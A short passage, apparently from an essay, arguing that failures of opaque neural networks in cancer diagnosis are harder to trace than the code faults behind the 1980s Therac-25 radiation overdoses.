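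The comparison with scanners is imperfect, because engineers understand how a scanner works even if doctors do not. After an accident, somebody can usually find the faulty part. Durán mentions the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators could trace those faults to particular errors in the code. If a network misses a cancer because of a feature that nobody can describe, investigators may be able to find out who approved the network and whether the tests were adequate, but not what went wrong inside it. Developers can retrain the network on similar cases, but they would have to test it again to find out whether that fixed the fault.
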